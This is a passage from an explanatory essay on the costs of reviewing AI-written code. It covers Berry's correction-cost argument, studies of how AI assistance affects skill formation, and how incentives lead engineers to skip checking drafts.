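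Both arguments are about reading code, but a test that compares −4 with −3 fails however natural the line looks. Reviewers can also test their own understanding by writing down what a function should return for a few awkward inputs before they run it. If they can't predict the answer, they know to look more closely.

### Correcting unfamiliar code

Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, argues in *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software* that correcting AI-written code could cost more than writing the program by hand. The argument starts from projects where programmers begin work before anyone knows what the customer wants. Berry reads older studies as showing that correcting a misunderstood requirement during programming costs about ten times as much as writing the code correctly at the start. At that ratio, correcting 10% of the code costs as much as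 writing the whole program.

Berry then applies this multiplier to AI-written code. If a quarter of a model's code is wrong, as early reports on ChatGPT suggested, correcting it would take 2.5 times as much effort as writing everything by hand. Berry expects the real figure to be higher, because the older studies assumed that programmers were correcting code they or their teammates had written. Someone correcting a model's code has to study it without knowing where the defects are, or whether there are any.

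The tenfold figure is the weakest part of the argument. The studies that Berry tabulates compare the cost of fixing a requirements mistake during programming with the cost of fixing it before programming starts, not with the cost of writing code. Their estimates also range from about 5 to 100 times, and they concern misunderstandings about what to build, which require rethinking that a rounding error in one line does not.

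Berry also advises teams to throw away buggy code and start again because this takes less effort in the long run. The 40-minute rewrite in the cost model shows that an engineer who follows this advice would never spend ten times as long correcting code as writing it.

The argument about unfamiliar code is stronger because it concerns the effort of checking, which the engineer has to make even when the draft is right. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people were somewhat better and faster at finding planted errors in code they had written themselves. The difference is in the direction Berry predicts but is far from tenfold. The methods they checked were short, and the gap might be wider for a large program.

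Berry says the claim is a hypothesis that still needs testing and that the evidence so far is anecdotal. One example is a study by the analytics company Uplevel, which compared about 800 developers using Copilot with the same developers a year earlier. It found no change in productivity and 41% more defects. Other things may have changed over the year, and Copilot has improved since. Later field results on speed are mixed but more favorable.

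A fair test would be expensive. Berry describes one in which some programmers write a program and then modify it, while others modify an AI-written program that meets the same specification. A project short enough for dozens of volunteers to complete would be too small to represent industrial software, and few companies would pay to build a large system several times.

### Skills that people don't learn

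Bainbridge (1983) explains in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operator, who is still responsible when something abnormal happens. An engineer who reviews AI-written code is in a similar position, and needs skills that people have usually learned by writing and debugging code themselves.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI interferes with that learning. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio lets a program run several operations at overlapping times. Half of the developers, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o chat assistant capable of writing complete and correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

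The developers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, though the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The largest gap was on questions about debugging. Developers without AI had run into more errors and probably learned from having to resolve them. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance, but all of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI did not.

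The researchers also watched the screen recordings and grouped the developers by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time in minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
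| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more interested in learning, so the table can't show that asking such questions would raise anyone else's score.

The experiment measured learning within about an hour, so it doesn't show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have. It tested a chat assistant, and Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) predicts that coding agents, which require less involvement from the user, would have larger effects. Anthropic supported the research and sells such an agent, so it had no obvious interest in this result.

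Two studies of other tasks had similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option of asking it for help, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and compared their records with whether they qualified for contests that ban AI. The results were consistent with AI harming skill when it replaced practice, while people who used it alongside practice still qualified.

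Nobody has shown such an effect across the profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover many people but don't show what they learn.

The model treats each function separately, so it misses effects that build up over time. Suppose years of relying on AI lowered an engineer's detection rate from 70% to 60%. If each missed error loses 300 minutes, the average time per function would rise from 31.1 to 36.8 minutes, which is still less than writing it by hand. If each missed error loses 3,000 minutes, the average would rise from 193.1 to 252.8. A company that needs skilled reviewers therefore has reason to let junior engineers do some work by hand, even when the tool would be faster in the short term.

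### Who pays for an escaped error

The person who decides how carefully to check the code may not be the one who bears the loss if it is wrong. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that people who pass on unchecked AI output shift the work of correcting it to reviewers, colleagues and managers.

Suppose an error that gets through takes 3,000 minutes of the company's time, but only 60 of those minutes fall on the engineer who let it through. Including time spent on errors, each function then takes the engineer an average of 13 minutes if they accept drafts unread, 16.7 if they check them and 41.8 if they write the code by hand, so it makes sense for the engineer to skip the check. But accepting drafts unread uses an average of 601 minutes of the company's time per function, compared with 130 for writing by hand.

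More errors can escape when the tool is more accurate. If only half of the drafts were right, the same engineer would save time by checking them, and 15% of functions would contain an escaped error. If 80% were right, the engineer would stop checking, and the share would rise to 20%.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove that this can happen in a more general model, even if workers are perfectly rational and know how reliable the AI is. Workers who are good at checking become more valuable to their employer with AI, while those who are bad at it can become less valuable. A small difference in ability can determine whether someone works by hand or delegates everything.

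The paper uses the records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays to show how real data would fit its model. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts' full diagnosis in 44.7% of cases. With AI, the clinician matched it in 39.5% and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched it in 36.8%. The clinician's accuracy fell by only two cases, too few to conclude much about clinicians in general, but an employer who measured only speed would have seen an improvement.

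Requiring a named person to approve each change makes responsibility clearer, but it doesn't give the reviewer time to read the code. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model, paying workers for checks that the employer can observe led more of them to check. For code, an employer could ask for the inputs the engineer tried and the outputs of both programs, which are harder to provide without checking than an approval.
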